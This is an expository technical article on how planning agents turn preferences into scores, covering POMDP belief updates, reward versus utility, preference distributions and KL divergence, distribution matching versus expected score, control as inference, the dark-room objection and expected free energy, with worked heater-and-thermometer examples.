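# How planning agents score predicted observations by desirability

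## Background: predicting, scoring and choosing

A planning agent chooses what to do by predicting where each available course of action would lead and comparing the predictions. Examples include a delivery robot that picks a route and a board game program that looks several moves ahead. The comparison needs a common measure, usually a single number for each prediction, called its score, that represents how desirable the predicted outcome is.

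Agents with very different designs run through the same cycle. The agent infers the probable state of the world from its sensor data. It considers several courses of action, predicts what its sensors would register under each, and scores the predictions. It then takes the first action of a course that scores well and repeats the cycle with new data. *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction* (Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein, 2024) describes the version of this cycle used in active inference, a theory of perception and action with roots in neuroscience. In this version, the agent uses sensor data only to correct its estimate of the world, and it acts on what the corrected estimate implies about the future.

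### Terms

Suppose an agent looks after a room that is either warm or cold. The agent can't observe the room's state directly, but it has a thermometer that shows "warm" or "cold" and is right nine times in ten. It can run a heater for an hour or leave it off.

| Term | Meaning | In the room |
|---|---|---|
| Observation (o) | What reaches the agent's sensors at one moment | The thermometer shows "cold" |
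| Hidden state (s) | The condition of the world that produces observations and that the agent can only infer | The room really is cold |
| Belief (b) | The agent's probability distribution over hidden states | 10% warm, 90% cold |
| World model | The part of the agent that predicts future states or observations from a belief and a sequence of actions | An hour of heating warms a cold room with probability 0.8 |
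| Plan | A candidate sequence of future actions | Heat for an hour, then switch off |
| Reward (R) | A number for what happens at a single step | 1 for a "warm" reading, 0 for "cold" |
| Utility (u) | A number for an outcome taken as a whole, often an entire history | 1 for a day without two "cold" readings in a row, 0 otherwise |
| KL divergence | A non-negative measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, zero only when they are equal | 0.37 between the belief after a "cold" reading and the even odds before it |

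The last row needs a formula. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence of a distribution q from a distribution p is

D(q‖p) = Σ q(x) ln [q(x)/p(x)],

with the sum running over all possible outcomes x. For the belief in the table this comes to 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.37. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.51, so the order matters and the KL divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense.

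Active-inference papers use "policy" to mean a plan, which is a fixed sequence of actions, whereas in reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from rewards) a policy is a rule that assigns an action to every situation. Unlike a fixed sequence, such a rule can respond to the next observation, although replanning at every step recovers much of this flexibility.

### The partially observable Markov decision process

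The standard formal description of such an agent and its world is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Operations researchers developed it, and *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) set it out for artificial intelligence. When the agent acts, the world moves to a new state. The process is called "Markov" because the probability of each new state depends only on the old state and the action. The agent does not see the new state, but receives an observation whose probability depends on it. The agent tries to maximize the expected sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less.

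In symbols, Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen (2022), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics*, write the process as a tuple ⟨h, S, A, Ω, T, O, R, γ, b₀⟩:

- h is the number of steps, and S, A and Ω are the sets of states, actions and observations;
- T gives P(s′|s,a), the probability of landing in state s′ after action a in state s;
- O gives P(o′|s′,a), the probability of observing o′ on arrival in s′;
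- R(s,a) is the reward for action a in state s;
- γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards, and b₀ is the starting belief.

Three calculations follow. Bayes' rule updates the belief after action a and observation o′:

b′(s′) = P(o′|s′,a) Σₛ P(s′|s,a) b(s) / η(o′|b,a).

The denominator η makes the new belief sum to one. It is also the probability, before the agent looks, that it will observe o′. For a plan of one action, η is the predicted distribution q(o|plan).

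Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with a corridor of four squares. The third square is the goal, and the other three look exactly alike. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way. Suppose an agent starts out believing it is equally likely to be in any of the three ordinary squares. If it tries to move east twice and never sees the goal, its belief that it is in the right-most square rises to 0.736. The agent arrives at this belief by combining its actions and observations, and could not get it from any single observation.

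Next, the agent averages the reward over its belief, R(b,a) = Σₛ R(s,a) b(s). Lauri and colleagues illustrate this with the Tiger problem, a textbook case in which an agent faces two doors, one hiding a treasure (reward 10) and the other a tiger (reward −100). Listening has a reward of −1 and locates the tiger correctly with probability 0.85. If the agent believes the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, opening one has an expected reward of −45. After one listen, opening the better door has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, which is worse than the −1 for listening again. If a second listen agrees with the first, the agent's belief that the treasure is behind the better door rises to about 0.97, and the expected reward of opening it rises to about 6.7.

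Finally, the agent looks beyond the next step. Write V_t(b) for the most reward that it can expect from belief b with t decisions left. Then

V_t(b) = max over a of [ R(b,a) + γ Σ_o′ η(o′|b,a) V_{t−1}(b′) ].

The best action maximises expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the beliefs it may lead to, each weighted by the probability of the observation that would produce it.

### One cycle in the room

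Suppose an hour of heating warms a cold room with probability 0.8 and always keeps a warm room warm. With the heater off for an hour, a warm room stays warm with probability 0.7 and a cold room stays cold. The agent initially considers the room equally likely to be warm or cold. A "warm" reading scores 1 and a "cold" reading scores 0.

When the thermometer shows "cold", the probability that the room is warm falls to (0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.1.

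The agent predicts that if it turns the heater on, the room will be warm with probability 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82. The thermometer errs one time in ten, so it will read "warm" with probability 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.756. If the heater stays off, the room will be warm with probability 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, and the thermometer will read "warm" with probability 0.9 × 0.07 + 0.1 × 0.93 = 0.156.

The expected score of a plan is Σ q(o|plan) R(o), which here equals the probability of a "warm" reading: 0.756 for heating and 0.156 for waiting. The agent turns on the heater. (The POMDP attaches reward to states and actions, but a reward on readings fits the same mould. R(s, heat) is then the average reading score that heating produces from state s, which is 0.9 from a warm room and 0.74 from a cold one, and 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.74 is again 0.756.)

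An hour later the thermometer gives a new reading. If it is "warm", the belief that the room is warm rises to 0.976. If it is "cold", the belief falls only to 0.336, because the heater usually works and the thermometer sometimes fails. Either way, the agent plans again from the new belief.

Active inference follows the same steps. In *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time*, van Oostrum, Langer and Ay (2024) derive the belief update and the predicted observations from Bayes' rule, and their agent carries out one action and discards the rest of its plan. They represent the agent's preferences as a probability distribution over observations and keep it separate from the model that makes the predictions. Otherwise, a preference for "warm" readings would bias the agent's predictions of them.

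### What a score can attach to

In the cycle above, the agent scored an observation, the word on the thermometer. It could instead score the hidden state, giving 1 when the room is warm whatever the thermometer shows. Heating then scores 0.82 and waiting 0.07. The ranking is the same, but the scores differ from those for observations, and the difference grows once the reading arrives. A "cold" reading after an hour of heating scores 0 as an observation, while the hidden state has an expected score of 0.336. Cupping a warm hand around the thermometer would raise the observation's score without warming the room.

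An agent that scores hidden states never sees the state, so it averages the reward over its belief. It then appears to collect reward merely for believing that things are going well. Kaelbling and colleagues answer that the belief comes from a correct model of the world, so its probabilities are the true ones and the average is the true expected reward. This holds only as far as the model is correct. If the room's thermometer is right six times in ten but the agent's model assumes nine, a "cold" reading leaves a 0.4 chance that the room is warm, which the agent puts at 0.1. The agent then scores waiting at 0.07 instead of the true 0.28.

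The third possibility is to score a whole history, the full record of actions and observations. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, starts from a utility function that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every finite history. Reward is a special case: the utility of a history is then just the reward in its latest observation. The general form can express more. Take the utility from the table, which is 1 unless two "cold" readings come in a row, and apply it to a day of two readings. No sum of fixed scores for single readings reproduces it. The histories warm–warm, warm–cold and cold–warm must all come out equal, so neither reading can make any difference, and cold–cold would have to equal them too. (A reward can do the job if the state also records the previous reading.)

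Hibbard also combines histories with hidden states. His agent infers a model of its environment, works out how probable each sequence of hidden states is given its past actions and observations, and averages a utility over those sequences. So even when an agent scores histories, its designer must still choose between histories of observations and histories of states.

Scoring whole histories can leave expected utility undefined. de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, considers an agent whose hypotheses include every computable environment. He proves that an unbounded utility function leaves the expected utility of every policy undefined, under assumptions that include one he calls "not-so-plausible". Hibbard avoids this by keeping utility between 0 and 1. Another problem is that a history may end early. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in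 Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give an example in which one action always gives a reward of 1, while the other gives 2 half the time and otherwise ends the interaction. If successive rewards are weighted by a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, always choosing the first action is worth 1 and always choosing the second is worth 2/3. This ranking assumes that everything after the end counts as zero. With a more general utility function, the designer must either decide what a truncated history is worth or treat the missing future as unknown.

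### Scores before acting, rewards after

In the room example, 0.756 is a forecast that the agent computes before touching the heater. An hour later, the agent receives a reading worth either 1 or 0. *An active inference theory of wine tasting and expertise* makes the same distinction between perception and planning. A taster who has already noticed citrus and sharp acidity revises a guess about the wine, but a taster deciding whether to swirl the glass has to evaluate aromas they have not smelled yet.

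A designer can build the scoring rule R into the agent, which then scores any imagined reading without outside help. Alternatively, a reward can arrive with each observation, as when a person presses a button whenever the room feels comfortable, and the agent must then predict the button presses. Heinisch observes in *Universal agents and utility functions* that a utility function is harder to specify than a reward signal because its designer has to know it ahead of time. Turning a reward signal into a utility function is easy, since the function can read the rewards from the history. Planning for robots often mixes the two approaches. According to Lauri and colleagues, some models come from a domain expert and others from data that engineers gather before planning starts.

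### Four lineages

In optimal control, the engineering discipline of steering systems, the score is a cost to be minimised. *Risk-Averse Planning Under Uncertainty* (2019) follows this convention and defines a POMDP with a non-negative cost for each state and action instead of a reward. A cost is equivalent to a reward with the sign reversed and a constant added.

Reinforcement learning agents are trained to maximise reward. Wyeth and Hutter quote Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", which is that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. They add that results about when a sum of rewards can represent a given set of preferences typically rely on Markov assumptions, which fail for agents that must cope with arbitrary environments.

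A third tradition, the theory of universal agents, covers such agents. It grew out of AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a general agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and maximises expected reward across all of them. No computer can run it exactly. Hibbard, de Blanc and others replaced the reward with utilities over histories, and Wyeth and Hutter were still working out the mathematics of that change in 2025.

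Active inference, developed by Karl Friston and his collaborators, recasts the cost function of control theory as a belief. *What is value* sets out this approach as a replacement for both optimal control and reinforcement learning. In *The anatomy of choice* (2013), Friston, Schwartenbeck and colleagues describe an agent that acts to reduce the KL divergence between the future states it desires and those it can attain. By 2015, in *Active inference and epistemic value*, Friston, Rigoli and colleagues were using expected free energy, which combines expected utility with the value of information. These models encode the agent's values in its prior beliefs instead of storing them separately. *Hierarchical Active Inference* equates the incentive value of an outcome with the logarithm of its prior probability, so an outcome the agent wants is one it expects in advance to bring about.

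## Turning preferences into a score

Active-inference researchers equate the value of an outcome with the logarithm of its probability, so a designer can convert rewards into a probability distribution or a distribution into rewards. How the agent uses the distribution matters more, because different aims sometimes lead to different actions. The agent can seek the observations that the distribution favours most, or it can try to make its observations occur in the same proportions as in the distribution.

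### The exponential link

Let R(o) be the reward for observation o, and let λ be a positive number, the preference strength. The preference distribution is

p*(o) = exp(λR(o)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(λR(o))

and the sum runs over all possible observations. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives

ln p*(o) = λR(o) − ln Z.

The log-preference is the reward multiplied by λ, minus ln Z, which is the same for every observation. The preference distribution has the same form as the Boltzmann distribution in physics, with 1/λ as the temperature. The exponential function is suitable because it turns sums into products, and rewards add up over time while the probabilities of independent events multiply.

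In the room with the thermometer, a "warm" reading has a reward of 1 and a "cold" reading has a reward of 0. Setting λ to ln 4, or about 1.39, gives p*(warm) = 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8 and p*(cold) = 0.2. With λ = 0 the two readings are equally probable, and with λ = 10 "warm" has a probability of 0.99995. Adding 5 to both rewards doesn't change the probabilities, because the extra factor also appears in Z and cancels. Doubling both rewards has the same effect as doubling λ, so the distribution alone doesn't determine R and λ separately.

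Conversely, any distribution without zeros gives a reward, R(o) = ln p*(o)/λ, up to a constant. But if a designer sets p*(cold) to 0 to express a strong dislike of the cold, a "cold" reading has a log-preference of minus infinity. Every plan in the room carries some chance of a "cold" reading, so every plan scores minus infinity and the agent can't choose between them.

(Readers who check the formula against the literature should watch the sign. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, print the exponent as minus the reward, but they also describe the observation with the largest reward as the most desired, which requires a plus.)

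### Preferences as a code

The negative log-preference can be read as a message length in data compression. An efficient code gives more common messages shorter strings, and the ideal length for a message of probability p is −log₂ p bits. Fractional lengths make sense as averages, since an encoder can pack many messages together. Under a code designed for p*, a "warm" reading takes 0.32 bits and a "cold" reading takes 2.32.

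The expected code length of the observation that a plan produces is

−Σ q(o|plan) log₂ p*(o) = [ln Z − λ Σ q(o|plan) R(o)] / ln 2.

On the right-hand side, only the expected reward depends on the plan, and it has a minus sign. So the plan with the shortest expected code length also has the highest expected reward. This holds for any utility function, as long as Z is finite. In the room, heating leads to a "warm" reading with probability 0.756. Its expected code length is 0.81 bits, compared with 2.01 bits for waiting.

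The agent keeps its code fixed and acts on the world until the world's output takes few bits to encode, whereas an engineer compressing data normally adapts the code to the data. The agent has to act because the code is usually a poor description of what would happen if the agent did nothing.

Z is always finite when there are finitely many possible observations, as with any digital sensor. It can be infinite when the agent scores whole histories of unlimited length. Suppose the utility of a history is n, the number of "warm" readings in it. The terms exp(λn) then grow without limit, and no distribution has the required proportions. Bounding the utility keeps expected utility well defined, but Z can still be infinite, which leaves p* undefined. For example, Hibbard's utilities lie between 0 and 1, so each of the infinitely many finite histories adds at least 1 to Z.

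The designer can avoid this by limiting the length of the histories, or can ignore Z and compare plans only by the difference in their expected code lengths. If the list of histories stops at some large number N, ln Z is finite and cancels out of the comparison, however large N is. The plans can still be ranked, although no actual code has these lengths.

### Expected score and distribution matching

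The expected code length, in natural-log units, is a quantity that statisticians call the cross-entropy. It splits into two parts:

−Σ q(o) ln p*(o) = H(q) + D(q‖p*).

The entropy of the predicted observations, H(q) = −Σ q(o) ln q(o), measures how uncertain the agent is about what it will observe. It is zero when the agent is certain. D(q‖p*) is the KL divergence between the predicted observations and the preferred ones.

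An agent that maximises its expected score minimises the whole sum, so it looks for observations that resemble p* and are predictable. An agent that uses distribution matching minimises only the KL divergence, so it has no reason to prefer predictable observations.

Suppose the room's owner installs a better heater with two settings. Plan A produces a "warm" reading every time, and plan B produces one 80% of the time. The table compares the plans when p*(warm) is 0.8, and again when λ is four times as large.

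| | Plan A: always "warm" | Plan B: "warm" 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the readings | 0 | 0.50 |
| Expected log-preference, p*(warm) = 0.8 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| KL divergence, p*(warm) = 0.8 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Expected log-preference, p*(warm) = 0.996 | −0.004 | −1.11 |
| KL divergence, p*(warm) = 0.996 | 0.004 | 0.61 |

With the original preferences, an agent that maximises expected score picks plan A, since its score of −0.22 is higher than plan B's −0.50. A matching agent picks plan B because it reproduces the preferred proportions exactly. With the stronger preferences, both agents pick plan A.

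To see why λ changes the matching agent's mind, write the reward into the divergence:

D(q‖p*) = ln Z − λ Σ q(o)R(o) − H(q).

Minimising this is the same as maximising the expected reward plus H(q)/λ. The second term is a bonus for unpredictable observations, and it shrinks as λ grows. In the example, plan A starts to score better than plan B when λ reaches about 2.5, which corresponds to p*(warm) = 0.92.

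Under expected score alone, λ has no such influence. The score of a plan is λ times its expected reward, minus ln Z. Changing λ stretches all the scores by the same factor and shifts them by the same amount, so their order stays the same whether λ is 0.01 or 100. (λ does matter once the agent adds something else to the score, such as a term for information gain.)

Millidge, Seth and Buckley call the two rules the "evidence objective" and the "divergence objective". They tested both on a preference distribution with two humps, centred at 1 and 4. Under the evidence objective, the predicted observations formed a very narrow spike at the highest point of the preference distribution, while under the divergence objective they reproduced both humps almost perfectly. Millidge and colleagues also note that the rules coincide when the preference distribution has a single sharp peak, which is the limit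 of large λ.

They suggest that matching could explain a puzzle in psychology. When one option pays off 90% of the time and another pays off 10% of the time, people often choose the worse option in about one trial out of ten, although they would earn more by always choosing the better one. They think this may be the natural result of minimising a divergence. But if people have preferences over being rewarded or not, matching leads to this behaviour only when p*(reward) is 0.82, because someone who chooses this way gets a reward in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of trials. If p*(reward) is 0.9 or more, a matching agent always chooses the better option. The choices therefore can't confirm the theory without an independent measurement of p*.

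*Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) argues that matching makes an agent cautious. It considers a T-shaped maze in which one upper arm pays $1,000 per time step and the other costs $1,000. A cue at the bottom reveals which arm pays. On the first move, visiting the cue and visiting a random upper arm both have an expected reward of zero, and either visit tells the agent which arm pays. In the paper's account, an active-inference agent goes to the cue, while an agent that maximises expected reward has no reason to prefer it.

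The formula above doesn't support this for the preferences Da Costa and colleagues give. Their log-preferences are proportional to dollars, and they measure the divergence over hidden states. Both moves have the same expected reward and leave the agent as uncertain as it was at the start about which arm pays, so the entropies are also equal and the two divergences are identical. Caution would have to come from preferences that penalise a loss more than they reward an equal gain. Da Costa and colleagues observe that changing the penalty from −1,000 to −1,001 would make the reward-maximising agent go to the cue as well. They object that tuning rewards like this is impractical in complex environments, but a designer who writes p* by hand faces the same difficulty.

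Matching also makes the choice depend on how much the designer includes in an observation. Suppose plan B works by drawing lots, and someone also draws the lots and shows them to the agent under plan A. The agent has no preference between the two possible lots, so p* gives each a probability of one half. An observation now consists of a reading and a lot, and its entropy is 0.50 under both plans. The KL divergence becomes 0.42 for plan A and 0.69 for plan B, so the matching agent switches to plan A, although nothing it has preferences about has changed. Both expected scores fall by ln 2, so their order stays the same.

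Whenever the plans have equal entropy, matching and expected score rank them the same way. A designer can therefore convert any expected-utility problem into a matching problem by adding to the description of the outcome until the entropies are equal.

### Fully probabilistic design

Control engineers developed distribution matching independently of neuroscientists. Miroslav Kárný, a Czech control theorist, developed fully probabilistic design, in which the designer writes an "ideal" probability distribution over the joint behaviour of the agent and its environment instead of a reward function. *Similarity-based transfer learning of decision policies* (2020) separates this distribution into one factor for how the environment should respond and another for which actions the agent should favour.

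Kungurtsev and Russo (2026), in *Towards Tsallis Fully Probabilistic Design*, give a compact statement of the problem and its solution. The agent chooses a random rule for acting, π(a|s), that minimises the KL divergence from the actual behaviour to the ideal. The best rule is

π(a|s) = p*(a|s) exp(−ω(s,a)) / γ(s).

Here p*(a|s) is the ideal probability of action a, and γ(s) makes the probabilities sum to one. At the last step, ω(s,a) is the KL divergence between the agent's predicted distribution over next states and the ideal one. At earlier steps, ω also includes the expected value of −ln γ at the next state, where −ln γ is the smallest divergence still to come. The agent can therefore start at the final step and work backwards, as in the POMDP calculation.

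In a one-step version of the original heater example, the thermometer reading is the state. The ideal is 80% "warm" readings, with no preference between heating and waiting. Heating produces "warm" with probability 0.756, a divergence of only 0.006 from the ideal, while waiting has a divergence of 0.96. The agent therefore heats with probability 0.72. If the owner is worried about the electricity bill and wants the heater to run one hour in five, the probability of heating drops to 0.39. The ideal for actions thus penalizes actions the owner wants to limit, and it also keeps the agent's behaviour random.

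Some requirements are awkward to express as an ideal distribution. *Probabilistic design of optimal sequential decision-making algorithms in learning and control* (2022) describes a self-driving car whose ideal distribution represents the route its passengers like, while a separate cost represents road and parking conditions. Engineers call this combination KL control.

Using the KL divergence is a design choice. With it, the divergence of a whole trajectory is the sum of the expected divergences at each step, so the agent can plan in a single backward pass. Kungurtsev and Russo replace it with the Tsallis divergence, a family of measures with an adjustable sensitivity to rare events. The total is then no longer a simple sum over steps, and their method has to repeat the backward pass until the result converges. Two designers who choose the same ideal distribution but different divergences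 could therefore end up with different agents if neither agent can reach the ideal.

### Control as inference

Another approach keeps the reward function and turns planning into a question about probabilities: if everything goes optimally, which actions did the agent probably take? Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, adds a yes-or-no "optimality" variable to each time step, with

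P(optimal | s,a) = exp(R(s,a)).

The agent never observes this variable. It assumes that the answer is "yes" at every step and uses Bayes' rule to work out which trajectories are probable:

P(trajectory | optimal throughout) ∝ P(trajectory) × exp(total reward).

If each action has only one possible result, the most probable trajectory is the one with the highest total reward, so finding the best plan becomes a standard problem of statistical inference. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that this view lets researchers apply any method of approximate inference to planning, and use the same model in reverse to estimate someone's rewards from their behaviour.

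A probability can't exceed one, so the formula requires rewards of zero or less. If the rewards have an upper limit, subtracting that limit from every reward meets this requirement, and the constant shift doesn't affect the agent's choice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* mentions the alternative of treating exp(R/τ) as a weight that need not be a probability. The temperature τ is 1/λ in the notation used here.

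A more serious problem arises when the results of actions are uncertain. Suppose a safe plan has a reward of −2, while a gamble has a reward of 0 one time in five and −10 otherwise. Their expected rewards are −2 and −8. The probability of "optimal" is exp(−2) = 0.135 for the safe plan and 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × exp(−10), or about 0.200, for the gamble. If both plans were equally probable beforehand, the gamble now has a probability of 0.60. The agent assumes that things went well and infers that the gamble probably succeeded, as if it could control its luck.

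Levine avoids this by letting the inference change only the probabilities of the actions, not the agent's predictions of how the world responds. The agent then averages the reward itself instead of exp(R), and the safe plan's probability rises to 0.998. The objective becomes the expected reward plus a bonus for randomness in the actions. As rewards become very large, the bonus becomes negligible and the method turns into ordinary reinforcement learning.

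This correction also separates control as inference from matching a fixed ideal. In Levine's method, the target is the agent's own prediction of how the world will respond, reweighted by the exponential of the reward. Unpredictability in the world appears in both the prediction and the target, so it cancels, and the agent gets a bonus only for random actions. An agent that matches a fixed ideal, as in fully probabilistic design, gets a bonus for random readings. With the two-setting heater and λ = ln 4, control as inference gives plan A a probability of 0.57, while fully probabilistic design, with an ideal of 80% "warm" readings and no preference between the plans, gives it 0.44.

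*Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) disputes the meaning of the optimality variable. In ordinary language, the probability that an action is optimal is the probability that the best policy would take it, and it should depend on what the agent doesn't yet know about its environment. The exponential of the reward, exp(R), is a different quantity. The paper concludes that the resulting probabilities can be arbitrarily poor, and that agents that use them can fail in simple environments that require prolonged exploration. This criticism doesn't affect the algebra, but it weakens the idea that calling exp(R) a probability gives the agent a sound way to handle uncertainty.

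### Perception and action with one target

*Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (Hafner, Ortega and colleagues, 2020) extends matching to include the agent's beliefs. It compares two joint distributions over all of the agent's observations and internal representations. The actual distribution combines the world's output with the agent's beliefs. The target distribution both models how observations arise and specifies which ones the agent prefers. The agent minimises the KL divergence between the actual and target distributions.

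The agent can't change past observations, so it can only adjust its beliefs about them, and minimising the divergence amounts to approximate Bayesian inference. It can also act to change what it will observe in the future. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) shows that the joint divergence is at least as large as the divergence between observations alone, so reducing the joint divergence also limits the divergence between observations. A designer can include a task by multiplying the target by exp(R), where R is the reward. If the target is only this factor, the agent is a reinforcement learner with an added preference for randomness.

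Hafner and colleagues, who include Karl Friston, the originator of active inference, contrast that approach with divergence minimisation. In their account, active inference aims for the most probable observations under the model, whereas divergence minimisation aims for observations in proportion to their probability under the model. The difference would be greatest once an agent had nothing left to learn. An active-inference agent would then settle on the single most probable input, while a divergence-minimising agent would continue to sample a range of inputs. They suggest that an agent with a flexible world model as its target might explore widely and adapt to new conditions without any task reward.

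Their paper contains no experiments, and it supports this suggestion by showing that many existing methods fit the framework. This is weak evidence because, as they acknowledge, the KL divergence can "trivially" describe any settled system by taking what the system does as its target. A heater jammed off would count as a perfect success if its target were permanently cold readings. The framework makes a real prediction only when the target is set independently of the behaviour being explained.

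### The dark-room problem

If a preference is a kind of expectation, then an agent that gets what it wants avoids surprise. Critics of active inference make the well-known objection that an agent that wanted to avoid surprise should find a dark, silent room and stay there, since such a room offers almost no surprises, yet animals plainly don't do this.

The standard reply is that surprise depends on the distribution used to measure it, because the surprise of an observation is minus the logarithm of its probability. If the probability comes from the agent's predictions, the average surprise of a plan is H(q). This is zero for any plan with a certain outcome, so a room that is certain to stay cold is as good as one that is certain to stay warm. If the probability comes from p*, the average surprise is the cross-entropy, and a permanently "cold" reading has a surprise of 1.61, against 0.22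 for a permanently "warm" one. Hunger and darkness are surprising to an animal in this second sense, even when it confidently predicts them.

The reply works only if the preferences rule out the dark room. An agent with no strong preferences might have a p* spread evenly over 1,000 different scenes, one of them a dark room. Every plan, including staying in the dark, then has an expected log-preference of −6.9, so an agent that maximises expected score has no reason to leave. A matching agent does, because staying in the dark gives a KL divergence of 6.9, and visiting all the scenes equally often reduces it to zero. Hafner and colleagues also warn that minimising surprise can have trivial solutions, and they rely on matching and information-gain terms to prevent these.

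Critics answer the standard reply by arguing that if "unsurprising" means "probable under the distribution that represents what the agent wants", the theory has renamed utility and explained nothing. The exponential link gives them considerable support. *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) states that active inference needs no explicit reward function. The designer doesn't have to write one down, but the logarithm of the designer's preferred distribution serves as one.

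Friston, Da Costa and colleagues partly concede the point in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022), where they call the principle behind active inference "(almost) tautological". They compare it to the principle of least action in physics, which doesn't explain how to throw a ball. In their view, a researcher makes a testable claim only by committing to a specific model of a specific animal or machine. The dark room therefore can't refute the general principle, but explaining why an animal leaves the room requires such a model.

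The critics are right that maximising expected log-preference is maximising reward under another name, but distribution-matching agents follow a different decision rule. A matching agent with p*(warm) = 0.8 strictly prefers "warm" 80% of the time (divergence 0) to permanent "warm" (0.22) or permanent "cold" (1.61). No reward for single readings can produce this preference, because the expected utility of a mixture always lies between the utilities of its components. A utility over long histories could reproduce it by giving a high value to histories in which four readings out of five are "warm".

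### Two distributions, one symbol

Notation has made this dispute harder to follow. Da Costa and colleagues write P(s,o|a,h) for the agent's predictions after action a and history h, and P(s,o|h) for its preferences, using the same P for both. Under the ordinary rules of probability, dropping the action means averaging over it, so the preferences would have to be an average of the predictions, weighted by how often the agent takes each action.

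In the room example, any mixture of heating and waiting gives a "warm" reading with a probability between 0.156 and 0.756, so this would mean that an agent limited to these actions could never have a preference of 0.8 for "warm". Da Costa and colleagues intend the single distribution because they aim to describe how an agent actually behaves, and its long-run behaviour averages over its actions. The notation is misleading for a designer who wants to specify a goal that the agent may not be able to reach.

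Several researchers mark the difference in their notation. *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* writes p′ for preferred observations, and Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, put a tilde over any distribution that contains preferences. They also argue that the difference goes beyond notation. Control as inference adds the optimality variable to an otherwise neutral model of the world. Active inference, as they present it, builds the goals into the model, which then "preferentially predicts our preferences being fulfilled". They think this makes the model less flexible, because the same part of it can't represent both what the agent will observe and what it would like to observe. In return, active inference gains a drive to seek information that control as inference lacks.

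It isn't clear how deep this difference goes. In their own analysis, active inference becomes control as inference for a fully visible world when the preferences are moved from the prior over observations to the probability of an observation given a state. *Active Inference or Control as Inference* (2020) starts from control as inference in a partly hidden world and derives a formulation that it presents as equivalent to active inference. A designer can also avoid the loss of flexibility by keeping the preferences out of the predictive model, as van Oostrum and colleagues do.

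## Adding the value of information

The scores so far depend on what a plan leads the agent to observe, not on what it learns. In the Tiger problem, listening has a reward of −1 and no benefit until the agent uses what it heard to choose a door. An agent can account for this benefit by working out how each observation would change its later choices. Many active-inference agents instead add a term for learning to the score, which takes less computation. The resulting score is called expected free energy, and these agents choose plans that make it small.

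### Two forms of expected free energy

For a single step, the expected free energy of a plan is

G(plan) = −Σ q(o|plan) ln p*(o) − I(plan).

The sum is the expected log-preference. I(plan) is the expected information gain:

I(plan) = Σ_o q(o|plan) D(q(s|o,plan)‖q(s|plan)).

Here q(s|plan) is the agent's predicted belief about the hidden state before observing o, and q(s|o,plan) is the belief it would hold afterwards. The agent averages the KL divergence between the two over everything it might observe. Both terms of G have a minus sign, so an agent that minimises G seeks observations that it prefers and observations that would change its beliefs about the hidden state. Active-inference papers call the two terms pragmatic value and epistemic value.

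Other papers write the same quantity as

G(plan) = D(q(o|plan)‖p*(o)) + Σ_s q(s|plan) H[P(o|s)].

A distribution-matching agent minimises the KL divergence, which is called the risk. The remaining term, the ambiguity, is the average entropy of the sensor's readings when the hidden state is fixed. A thermometer that is right nine times in ten has an ambiguity of 0.325 nats (the unit of information when logarithms are natural), and a perfect thermometer has none.

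Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024), in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, prove that the two forms agree. Leaving the plan out of the notation, Bayes' rule gives

q(s|o)/q(s) = P(o|s)/q(o).

Taking logarithms and averaging over states and observations turns the left-hand side into the information gain:

I = Σ q(o,s) ln [P(o|s)/q(o)] = H(q(o)) − Σ_s q(s) H[P(o|s)].

So the information gain is the entropy of the observation minus the part that comes from sensor noise. Substituting this into the first form gives

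G = −Σ q(o) ln p*(o) − H(q(o)) + ambiguity,

and the first two terms on the right add up to D(q(o)‖p*(o)), which is the risk.

The proof requires the agent to update its belief exactly by Bayes' rule, using the same sensor model that produced the predictions. If the agent only approximates its beliefs, an extra term appears, equal to the KL divergence between the approximate belief and the exact one. The proof also requires that the plan affect the observation only through the hidden state. For a plan with several steps, the agent usually calculates G for each step and adds the results. This sum is an approximation and can count the same information twice.

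### Look or snack

Suppose a prize lies in one of two boxes, with equal probability. The agent has one hour. It can look at a cue that points to the right box nine times in ten, or it can eat a snack. The cue has a reward of 0 and the snack has a reward of 0.2. Snacking reveals nothing about the boxes. (The hidden state also includes what the agent is doing, so that the sensor model predicts a cue after looking and a snack after snacking. The agent already knows what it is doing, so this adds no information.)

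Whichever way the cue points, it moves the agent's belief from even odds to 90/10, a gain of 0.368 nats. The table gives both forms of G for two preference strengths.

| | Look, λ = 1 | Snack, λ = 1 | Look, λ = 3 | Snack, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minus expected log-preference | 1.170 | 0.970 | 1.341 | 0.741 |
| Information gain | 0.368 | 0 | 0.368 | 0 |
| Risk | 0.477 | 0.970 | 0.648 | 0.741 |
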